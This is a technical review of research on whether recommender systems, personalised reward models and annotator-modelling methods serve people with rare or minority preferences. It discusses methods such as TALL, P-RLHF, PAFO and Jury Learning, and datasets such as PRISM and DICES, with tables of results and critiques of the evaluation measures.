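In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared recommendation quality across five equal groups of users, sorted by how mainstream they were. They scored each user by the average overlap between that person's items and everyone else's. They attribute the poor results for niche users to two causes.

One problem is called "discrepancy modeling". A single model learns from people with conflicting tastes, and data from people unlike a given user may not help that user or may even do harm. The other is "unsynchronized learning", where the model learns some groups' tastes more slowly than others'. In one training run, recommendations for the most mainstream group were best after about 60 passes through the data, while those for the least mainstream group needed nearly 300. Stopping training early could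 therefore hurt niche users, and it could hurt the ten humour-lovers in the same way.

The recommender system TALL replaces the single model with 100 "expert" models and averages their predictions using different weights for each user. An expert gets more weight if it has a lower error on user data that the developers kept out of ordinary training. After an initial period, TALL also gives more weight in training to users for whom its errors are still falling quickly.

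The table compares TALL with MultVAE, a standard single model, for the least mainstream fifth of users and the most mainstream fifth. The scores are NDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items a user chose appear near the top of 20 recommendations.

| Dataset | Users | Single model | TALL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Least mainstream | 0.235 | 0.275 | 17% |
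| MovieLens 1M | Most mainstream | 0.455 | 0.473 | 4% |
| Yelp | Least mainstream | 0.069 | 0.077 | 13% |
| Yelp | Most mainstream | 0.136 | 0.151 | 11% |
| Amazon CDs and Vinyl | Least mainstream | 0.110 | 0.139 | 27% |
| Amazon CDs and Vinyl | Most mainstream | 0.160 | 0.201 | 26% |

TALL improved recommendations for niche users on all three datasets. The gap between niche and mainstream users narrowed on MovieLens but widened on Yelp and Amazon, where mainstream users gained more in absolute terms. Pan and colleagues wanted to improve results for niche users without harming anyone else, so a wider gap isn't a failure by their standard. Some of the improvement may come from using 100 models instead of one. TALL's average gain over LOCA, an earlier method with the same number of models, was about 6% for the least mainstream group.

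Tests of TALL's parts on MovieLens support the first cause more strongly than the second. The mixture of experts alone raised the least mainstream group's score from 0.235 to 0.271. Adjusting the pace of training as well raised it only to 0.275, but raised the most mainstream group's score by more than four times as much.

The overlap measure can also give people low scores just because their histories are short. It divides the number of items two people share by the number that at least one of them has, so a person with 20 films can score at most 0.1 against someone with 200, even if all 20 match. Some people in the least mainstream group may therefore have short histories rather than unusual tastes.

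Li, Urbano and Hanjalic instead trained a model to use a short vector for each user both to predict ratings and to reconstruct the user's written reviews. This penalises the model for discarding what is distinctive about a user. On Amazon and beer-review data, predictions improved significantly for non-mainstream users and stayed largely the same for mainstream users. Other researchers change how much each user's error counts, through cost-sensitive learning or CVaR matrix factorisation.

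### Are some users harder for any model to predict?

Niche users may also get poor recommendations because their choices are less regular. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, estimate how accurately any method could predict a person's next choice. They start from entropy, S, a measure of how uncertain that choice is given the person's history, and prove that

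best possible accuracy ≥ e^(−S)

If ten items are equally likely, for example, the formula gives 10%, which is exactly right.

Xu, Ding and Li applied this estimate to 11 real datasets, covering films, music, shopping and education. People who preferred less popular items tended to have less predictable histories, and the best recommender for each dataset tended to do worse for them. People with fewer recorded choices also tended to have less predictable histories. The estimates ranked the datasets by difficulty in nearly the same order as the best models' accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

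This makes it risky to blame compression for the whole gap between niche and mainstream users. But the estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't rule out high accuracy. Suppose a person picks one favourite half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,000 other items. Always predicting the favourite would be right 50% of the time, but the formula gives 1.6%. Xu, Ding and Li could calculate the true limit for two kinds of simulated history, and the estimate followed it closely on both.

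A more serious difficulty is that they estimate entropy from each person's own history. Someone who watches every film by a little-known director once, in no particular order, will look unpredictable, even though another fan's history could reveal which films that person is likely to watch. The lower accuracy of real recommenders for niche users doesn't show that these users are less predictable either, because mainstream bias would produce the same pattern. Picking someone's next film from thousands is also much harder than predicting which of two answers they will prefer, and a person with an unpredictable viewing history may be quite consistent about answers.

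Gras and colleagues provide more direct evidence that some unusual users have tastes a model can learn. They took 300 of their grey sheep and trained a separate model for each, using that person's ratings and those of the 1,500 ordinary users with the most similar ratings. The median error fell from 1.17 to 1.06. The error fell for 72% of these people, and by more than 10% for 54% of them. One in five had an error below 0.8, about the typical level for ordinary users. If their ratings had been pure noise, better-chosen training data would not have helped this much.

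For each person whose error had fallen by less than 10%, Gras and colleagues tried up to 500 random sets of ordinary users. They found a set that reduced the error by at least 10% for 62% of these people, but with so many attempts, a set could do this by chance.

Training one model on all the grey sheep together raised the median error to 1.27. That model had much less data, which may explain the result. These people may also have been unusual in different ways, so that one person's ratings did little to help predict another's. Even with the separate models, the median grey sheep had a larger error than most ordinary users. The remaining difference could come from erratic ratings, too few similar people or tastes that 20 dimensions cannot express.

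## Do personalised reward models serve people with rare preferences?

Personalised reward models can also fail people with rare preferences. In simulated populations, some methods predict these users' choices less accurately than a coin toss, while others close most of the accuracy gap between them and other users. There is less evidence from real people, and it does not yet show whether inaccurate predictions lead to worse responses.

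### One user who disagrees with the majority

Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one whose choices majority vote predicts less than 50% of the time. Their comparison of eight methods includes one clear case, User 8 in Personal-LLM, whose choices majority vote predicts only 33% of the time. Personal-LLM is a dataset with eight simulated users. Each user is an existing reward model whose scores stand in for one person's tastes.

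The table gives each method's accuracy on held-out choices.

| Method | How it adapts to the user | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | No further training | 40% | 65% |
| Shared model | Trains on everyone's choices together | 35% | 77% |
| Conditional model | Adds the user's ID to the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | Infers a vector from the user's choices | 35% | 77% |
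| Retrieval | Shows a language model three similar past choices | 60% | 47% |
| P-RLHF | Learns a vector for each user | 57% | 88% |
| Individual model | Trains on that user's choices alone | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | Learns across users to predict from a few examples | 81% | 71% |

The shared model learned the majority's preferences, so it was wrong about User 8 about two times in three. P-RLHF had the highest average accuracy. Compared with individual models, it was 14 points less accurate for User 8 but more accurate for six of the other seven users. GPO was the most accurate for User 8 but scored below 50% for two other users.

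VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Its average accuracy on this dataset also stayed within a point of the shared model's at every training size, so it may have learned not to use the user vector.

Reversing every prediction of the shared model would give about 65% accuracy for User 8, which is higher than P-RLHF's accuracy. Much of User 8's taste therefore seems to lie along an axis that the shared model already represents, but in the opposite direction, and a single negative weight could capture that part. User 8 looks more like a low-support user than an off-axis one, although the individual model's 71% accuracy suggests that reversal misses some of their taste.

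This is only one simulated user, with perfectly consistent choices and far more data than most people supply.

### The safety cost

Dong and colleagues also checked whether fitting a reward model to individual tastes damages its other abilities, a loss they call a "personalization tax". They started from a model that scored 92% on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with agreed right answers. Individual models scored 88% after training on Personal-LLM, 82% after P-SOUPS and 93% after the Reddit summaries.

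But the shared model lost more, scoring 83%, 70% and 87% on the same three datasets. Reasoning scores followed a similar pattern. On P-SOUPS, they fell from 84% to 77% with individual models and to 58% with the shared one. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on these preference data at all, and individual models limited it. Dong and colleagues do not give safety scores for each user, so we don't know how much fitting User 8 in particular reduced safety.

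### Simulated populations with rare tastes

In June 2026, Zhao, Ni and colleagues tested reward models on two larger simulated populations in the study that introduced their own method, PAFO.

Their version of Personal-LLM has eight responses to each prompt, and ten reward models score every response. Each simulated user is defined by ten weights, one for each reward model's score, and prefers the response with the higher weighted total. Each comparison pairs the user's favourite response with their least favourite, so the choices are clear-cut. Each of the 100 users has 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing.

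To measure how common a user's tastes are, Zhao, Ni and colleagues calculate a support rate:

support rate of user u = average, over u's comparisons, of the share of other users who would make the same choice

If 60 of the other 99 users agree with one of u's choices and 30 agree with another, u's support rate across the two choices is about 45%. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

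These 15 users do not necessarily have preferences that few others share. Zhao, Ni and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to one. At their setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, so the 100 users are close to being ten users copied about ten times each. The minority probably consists mostly of copies of one or two reward models that disagree with the rest.

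The other population uses DSP, a dataset of domain-specific preferences with five responses to each prompt, each in a different style. Each of the 500 simulated users always prefers one style: 60% prefer academic, 25% business, and 5% each entertainment, literature and the ordinary, unstyled response. A user's support rate is the share of users with the same favourite style, and the minority is the 75 users in the three smallest groups. Their tastes are rare here because few simulated users hold them, although a taste for ordinary responses would hardly be unusual outside the simulation.

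The table shows accuracy for each group. The last three rows are attempts to improve on P-RLHF.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
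| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The shared model's 31.5% on DSP is close to what the test's design implies. Each comparison sets a user's favourite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. For a user with a rare taste, two of those four are the popular styles. A shared model that ranks both popular styles above the rare ones gets every comparison with a popular style wrong and, on average, half of the rest right, so it scores 25%.

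VPL and GPO hardly improved on this, and on Personal-LLM they did worse for the minority than the shared model. P-RLHF did much better. On DSP, it cut the gap between the groups from 47 points to 9 with almost no loss to the majority. P-RLHF, an existing method, therefore accounts for most of the improvement from the shared model to PAFO.

The results for GPO and P-RLHF conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, in which GPO served the minority user best and P-RLHF did only slightly better than chance. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since Zhao, Ni and colleagues trained on 20 comparisons per user, while Dong and colleagues had a dataset with about 40,000 samples per user. The two teams also used different language models. So far, no method has performed consistently for minority users, even on versions of the same benchmark.

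P-RLHF and PAFO both rely on vectors for known users, so their results say little about newcomers with rare tastes.

### Measuring unfairness between users

Zhao, Ni and colleagues use three measures of how unevenly accuracy is distributed across users. The most direct is the slope of a straight line fitted to users' accuracy against their support rates. On Personal-LLM, the shared model's slope was 0.77, meaning accuracy rose by 7.7 points for every ten-point rise in support. The slope was 0.52 for P-RLHF and 0.42 for PAFO. On DSP, it was 0.68 for the shared model, 0.24 for P-RLHF and 0.17 for PAFO, and reweighting matched PAFO.

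The other two measures do not use support. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of per-user accuracy divided by its mean. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in accuracy between two users, divided by twice the mean. PAFO had lower values than every other method on both measures and both datasets.

Both measures also include noise, since each user has only 20 test comparisons. On DSP, PAFO's coefficient of variation was 0.13, but chance alone would produce about 0.12 even if PAFO were equally accurate for everyone. On Personal-LLM, chance would account for about 0.08 of PAFO's 0.13. The slope is more informative because random errors in individual users' accuracy do not systematically raise accuracy for users with common tastes.

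### Training specialists and combining them

PAFO stands for Pareto Fairness Optimization. A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. The method tries to achieve this by training a specialist for each group and then teaching a single model to imitate whichever specialist suits each user:

1. Train a personalised model on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority supplies most of the data, this model becomes the majority's specialist.
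2. Continue training copies of it on minority data to produce minority specialists.
3. Start the final model, called the student, as a copy of a minority specialist.
4. Train the student on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the specialist for that user's group acts as the teacher.

The teaching signal is the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a specialist's margin of 2 gives the user's choice a probability of 88%. If the student's margin is 0.5, its probability is 62%, and training pushes it towards 88%. The full training objective is

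L = α × L_choices + (1 − α) × L_teacher

Here L_choices is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, L_teacher is the mismatch between the student's and the specialist's probabilities, and α sets the balance between them.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues describe a simulated user with literary tastes who asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt and prefers a poem as the answer. P-RLHF gave the poem a margin of −3.77 over a plainer answer, which implies a probability of about 2% that the user prefers the poem. PAFO gave it a margin of 0.66, which implies about 66%.

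To see which steps matter, Zhao, Ni and colleagues tested several simpler versions.

| Version | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Majority specialist teaches for everyone | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Minority specialist, then further ordinary training | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
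| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, the specialist predicted minority choices about as well as P-RLHF predicted majority choices, and on DSP it did slightly better. The minority's tastes were therefore learnable from the available data, and noise alone does not explain P-RLHF's lower accuracy for them. But the specialist did badly for the majority, so a developer could not give it to everyone. PAFO kept about 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP, without making the majority worse off.

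For the Personal-LLM minority, PAFO got only 14 more of 300 test comparisons right than P-RLHF, and five more than reweighting. The DSP result is firmer because it comes from 1,500 minority comparisons. PAFO got about 72 more of those right than P-RLHF, and 26 more than reweighting.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues also tried only small weights for minority comparisons (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) and chose among them by majority accuracy. Even a weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to less than 19%, so these results do not show how well stronger weights would work.

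PAFO needs group labels in training, though not when it makes predictions. The simulation has these labels because its designers assigned every user's tastes. With real people, a developer would have to discover the groups first. A support rate is useful only if many people judge the same pairs, or if a model can predict how they would. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that PRISM has no systematic overlap between users and prompts, so developers cannot calculate support rates directly from it.

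Zhao, Ni and colleagues varied the share of users they called the minority (10%, 15% and 20%), and PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups each time. This tests whether the result depends on the cutoff between the groups, but not what happens when a developer puts people in the wrong group.

### Equal accuracy across a model's own clusters

*P-GenRM* offers more encouraging evidence, drawn from real people. Its reward model takes three of a user's past choices, generates a description of that user's likely preferences, turns the description into a scoring guide and uses it to score the candidate responses. The researchers cluster the descriptions around 50 prototypes and compare accuracy across clusters.

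PRISM's clusters range from 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105. Accuracy was 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when every cluster counted equally, so it was probably not much lower for small clusters than for large ones. By contrast, the accuracy of a shared Bradley–Terry model with 70 billion parameters fell from 63.4% to 60.6% when every cluster counted equally.

P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Accuracy measured on a cluster of 105 comparisons has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance could produce that much variation. The test therefore found no clear sign that P-GenRM serves some of these clusters worse than others.

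But this test could easily miss people with rare preferences. K-means assigns every description to its nearest prototype, however far away that is. Suppose a cluster contains 150 comparisons, eight of them from someone whose choices the model predicts correctly only 25% of the time. If accuracy on the other 142 is 67%, the cluster's accuracy is still about 65%. Because of the uniform effect, a rare taste may also have no cluster of its own, in which case counting clusters equally would not give it equal weight.

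Errors by P-GenRM can also hide a rare preference, because the clusters come from descriptions it inferred. If it infers a common taste for someone with an unusual one, that person ends up in a common cluster. The descriptions also depend on the prompt, so one person can appear in several clusters, and accuracy by cluster doesn't measure accuracy by person.

A fairer test would group people by information that the reward model did not produce. PRISM participants rated how much they care about qualities such as factuality, creativity and values. A developer could use these ratings to find people with unusual priorities and compare P-GenRM's accuracy for them with its accuracy for everyone else.

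P-GenRM can optionally score a response several times from the user's own history and several times from the histories of similar users. It then averages each set of scores and adds the two averages with equal weight. On PRISM, accuracy was 66.7% with 16 scores from the user's own history. Adding scores from eight similar users raised it to 68.1%, but adding scores from 16 lowered it to 64.6%, probably because the extra users were less similar. Scores from eight similar users alone gave 57.7%. Someone with rare tastes may not have even eight close matches, in which case using other people's scores could make predictions worse. This is another reason to test personalised reward models on people with rare tastes, for whom *P-GenRM* gives no results.

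### Does better accuracy produce better responses?

A less accurate reward model harms a user only if it changes the responses that user gets. Rezk and colleagues tested this link with reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences a language model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). The system picks the token v with the highest value of

log π(v) + λ r(v)

Here π(v) is the probability the language model gives token v, r(v) is the token's reward for this user, and λ sets the strength of the reward. If one token has a probability of 60% and another 30%, the second scores higher only if its reward exceeds the first's by more than 0.69/λ.

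Rezk and colleagues first checked whether the combined score ranked people's preferred responses above rejected ones. They ranked methods by this measure and by reward-model accuracy, then compared the two rankings. On Reddit summaries, Kendall's tau was between 0.08 and 0.31. A tau of 0.31 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 65% of pairs of methods, and 0.08 means they agree on 54%, barely better than chance.

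The paper's Pref-LaMP benchmark also tests the generated text itself. A language model writes titles for researchers' abstracts, and each title is scored by how many words it shares with the one the researcher wrote. A shared reward model ranked titles correctly 85% of the time, and LoRe 66% of the time. Yet when they guided a language model with 7 billion parameters, its titles had almost the same overlap scores, 45.96 and 45.97 out of 100. Without any reward model, the score was 45.46.

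Both rewards may have been too weak to change many tokens. Another possible explanation is that these reward models learned to judge whole responses, and Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that using such judgements to guide each token introduces error. Simply showing the language model similar examples from the user's past gave a score of 48.90.

The reward models' own scores did not reveal this weakness. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but guidance had raised their overlap with the real titles by only half a point. A developer who used the same reward model to guide and evaluate responses would have seen a near-perfect result.

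Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a similar gap when they used reward models in other ways. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the responses each model helped produce, as judged by a language model. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, response quality had a rank correlation of 0.09 with accuracy on a personalised version of PRISM and 0.26 with accuracy on their own benchmark. When they used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.37. With only six models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

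In some systems, personalising the reward model makes almost no difference to the quality of the selected response. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested five personalised reward models, including VPL and LoRe, at choosing among 64 responses. Replacing each user's fitted numbers or examples with another user's changed the quality of the selected response by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that the language model had already personalised all 64 responses, because it had read the user's profile. In such a system, someone with rare tastes depends mostly on how well the language model interprets their profile.

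Other results suggest that a personalised reward model can improve responses. *P-GenRM* reports that an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with its reward model scored 3.35 out of 5 for personal fit, up from 2.95. Three other language models gave the ratings. The test did not compare reward models of different accuracy, so it does not show how much accuracy mattered. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that findings about prediction also conflict. Some studies report that personalised methods beat unpersonalised ones, but Rezk and colleagues found the reverse on PRISM.

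All of these results are averages over users, and none separates people with rare preferences from the rest. They show that choosing a more accurate method may not improve the average response, but low accuracy could still harm a particular person, especially when it falls below 50%. For example, a system might write two answers in different styles and show the one with the higher reward. If its accuracy matches the shared model's on DSP, someone with a rare taste would see the answer they prefer about 31% of the time, compared with 50% if the system picked at random.

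## What do studies of annotator subgroups reveal about people outside the majority?

Long before chatbots, developers paid annotators to judge texts, for example to mark comments as hateful or to name the emotion in a post. Several annotators usually judge the same text, which rarely happens in PRISM. These datasets can therefore show how often real people disagree with the majority about a text, and sometimes whether the same people do so repeatedly.

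### How a majority vote hides consistent disagreement

Suppose five annotators label the same 100 comments as rude or acceptable. Twenty comments contain swearing, 20 are condescending and 60 are neither. Four annotators mark only the comments with swearing as rude. The fifth, Noor, doesn't mind swearing but marks the condescending comments as rude. By majority vote, the comments with swearing are rude and the other 80 are acceptable. The majority labels would be the same if Noor had agreed with everyone else or had answered at random.

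Publishing the share of votes would help a little, since it would show that 80% of annotators called the swearing rude and 20% called the condescension rude. But the shares would be the same if each of the five annotators had dissented on a different fifth of those comments. Only the individual labels show that one person disagreed every time because they had a different idea of what is rude.

Noor still agrees with the majority on 60 comments out of 100, which sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

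κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Noor and the majority each call 20% of comments rude, so their labels would match 68% of the time by chance. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Noor scores −0.25, which means Noor and the majority agree less often than they would by chance.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used kappa to measure how well each annotator agreed with the majority label in three public datasets. For "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. So did about a third of the 1,481 people who had judged whether texts were positive or negative. Agreement varied less between annotators for "joy". Each text had only three or four annotators on average, so a person's own vote often helped to form the majority, which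 raises these scores.

Careless labelling also lowers agreement, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. They urge developers to publish each annotator's labels so that other researchers can look for consistent differences.

### Modelling each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the same three researchers, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, also built models that learn from individual labels. Their main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. One model learned only the majority labels. A second approach trained a separate model for each annotator. A third, the multi-task model, used one shared network with a small output layer for each annotator.

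The F1 score is high only when a model finds most hateful posts and wrongly flags few others. At predicting the majority label, the multi-task model had an F1 score of 59.5, the majority-trained model 57.3 and the separate models 53.5. The multi-task model also beat the separate models at predicting individual labels, by 63.2 to 60.9. The separate models had too little data for many annotators, much like the separate reward models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

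The multi-task model still needed enough data from each annotator, even though they shared a network. In the emotion dataset, 29 of the 82 annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had no positive examples of a particular emotion. The multi-task model beat the majority-trained one on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. The score of 63.2 pools all labels, so it mostly reflects the annotators who labelled most, whether or not their views were unusual.

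*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise between majority-vote and individual-annotator models that groups annotators by how often they agree and models each group. It reports better results than either. But the groups work like prototypes, so a lone dissenter such as Noor could still be outvoted by the rest of her group.

### Juries of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that lets a developer decide whose judgements count by specifying the makeup of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system predicts how individual annotators who fit that description would rate a comment and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many such juries and takes the median of the averages.

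The system combines a language model with a recommender system. Its training data had 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The table shows its average error in predicting individual ratings of new comments, alongside the error of a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

| Annotators | Same prediction for everyone | Jury model |
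|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The standard model performed clearly worst for Black annotators, and the jury model removed most of that gap. But the researchers warned that a recommender's low-rank structure can group similar people and erase unusual perspectives. They could not rule this out for individuals, because their test had only about two ratings per annotator.

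### Who decides whether a conversation is safe?

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings of each item. In one part of DICES, 123 people in the United States judged all 350 conversations in a set where users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. (The other part has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United States.)

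Aroyo and colleagues found that the racial group with the most internal agreement depended on how they measured it. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was highest among White raters and lowest among multiracial raters. Each group had only 13 to 25 people.

Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe". A third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", so a majority label of "safe" can hide many objections.

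These figures exclude 19 of the 123 raters, whom the researchers removed for low-quality work. Warning signs included very fast answers and giving every conversation the same label. The filter is reasonable, but it could also remove someone who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were acceptable.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Preference datasets for chatbots record which answers people like, rather than whether they consider a text hateful or unsafe. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants through the online research platform Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. All participants spoke English, and the overall sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

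Most participants held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers mattered, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether a chatbot should match their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. In the American sample, even the model with the widest appeal would win only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen other models. Some of this variation comes from the questions people asked, or from chance, but Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different answers even to nearly identical questions.

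In a simulation, 100 people chose one model for the whole population. When all 100 were White, the average American appeared to do better than with a representative panel, but non-White Americans did worse.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, also includes a survey of 15,000 people who are not the dataset's annotators. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers came from opposite ends of one of two values dimensions, and another was balanced between them. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing individual self-expression.

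In every country, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

A preference can disappear before anyone votes, because the answers that people compare usually come from existing models. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated this way included a traditional answer. Someone who wants a traditional answer usually has to choose among four that aren't, so keeping that person's individual labels will not recover the preference. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60% by asking one model to write four answers with diverse values together.

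They used this technique to build Community Alignment, in which 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons. The median annotator made 67, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same answers. But groups this small often miss rare tastes. If 2% of people share a taste, about four in five random panels of ten will include nobody who has it.

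### How much does a person's group explain?

Demographic groups differ on average. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive comments were. Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, in a statistical model with a baseline rating of 2.0. Women's and men's ratings barely differed. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that chatbot preferences differ more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

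These averages don't predict any one person's judgments well. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that demographic and similar traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten datasets. Even at 10.6%, knowing these traits would reduce the typical error of a prediction by only about 5%. But the total variation includes differences between texts and random variation, so the traits may explain a larger share of the stable differences between people. They also matter more for some questions, and explained over 70% of the variation in responses to a US election survey.

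Annotator groups can differ on average and still overlap heavily. In the sentiment labels that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37. The gap was statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, there is only about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen White annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does.

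Demographic information can still improve predictions about individuals. In *Jury Learning*, it reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding each annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61, so about two thirds of the improvement came after identity was added. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that the researchers did not test identity without demographics, so demographics may have added little once the model had each annotator's identity. Identity does not help with new annotators who have not labelled anything. *Beyond Demographics* cites work by Deng and colleagues in which models that learned annotators' identities and labelling patterns did no better for new annotators than a text-only model.

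A person can also be unusual within every group they belong to. Noor may disagree with most women, most people her age and most people who vote the way she does. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) allows for this by treating each demographic group as a mixture of smaller communities that judge differently.

A model could predict 75% of choices correctly for 90% of people and only 35% for the other 10%. If the badly served people are spread evenly across sexes, ages and ethnic groups, accuracy will be 71% in every group, and a developer who checks only for gaps between groups will miss the problem. The similar errors for the four racial groups in *Jury Learning* could hide the same problem. Combining traits into narrower groups helps only if the unusual preference is more common in some of those groups, and the groups soon become small. *Jury Learning* had test ratings from 424 Hispanic annotators,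 but only 54 of them were conservative men.

### Predicting a person from their own judgements

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (July 2026) tried to predict people's judgements without using demographics. They showed a language model one to eight of a person's earlier judgements and asked it to predict how that person would judge a new pair of chatbot answers. The person could prefer either answer or choose "neutral", so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Of the 32 trained annotators, 21 judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, with ten doing both. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, 60 of which were used for testing.

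Accuracy averaged 48.0% on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness across four language models and every type of prompt. Without personal examples, it averaged 45.2% and 49.6%, respectively. The recommended version, which used eight examples and the annotator's spoken explanations of them, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Records of where people clicked and how long they looked often made predictions worse.

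He and colleagues tested whether it mattered whose examples the model saw by replacing an annotator's examples with those of other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the personal information helped a little.

They also compared PersonaJudge with predicting the majority label of the three people who judged each pair.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
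|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| The person's own most frequent label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| PersonaJudge, all judgements | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| PersonaJudge, when the person agreed with the majority | about 52% | about 58% |
| PersonaJudge, when the person disagreed | 36.7% | 36.0% |

The majority label has an unfair advantage because it comes from three real human answers, including the person's own. But it is always wrong when the person disagrees with the majority, which happened in 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements. Contrary to what He and colleagues argue, accuracy on these cases need not come from information about the individual, since random guessing would also be right about a third of the time.

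The evidence is somewhat better in cases where both the person and PersonaJudge departed from the majority. In those cases, PersonaJudge chose the person's actual label 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two remaining labels. Even this agreement may not reflect the person's individual preferences. If the majority calls two answers equal but one is slightly better, a dissenter will probably choose the better one, and so will a competent judge who knows nothing about the dissenter.

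People who disagreed with other annotators more often were harder to predict, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness, but some of them may have gained most from personal examples. On harmlessness, the seven annotators whom the unpersonalised judges predicted worst gained 16 points on average, while the seven they predicted best lost six. On helpfulness, the worst-predicted group gained eight points and the best-predicted group lost two. Chance probably exaggerates the contrast, because each person had only 60 test judgements per task.

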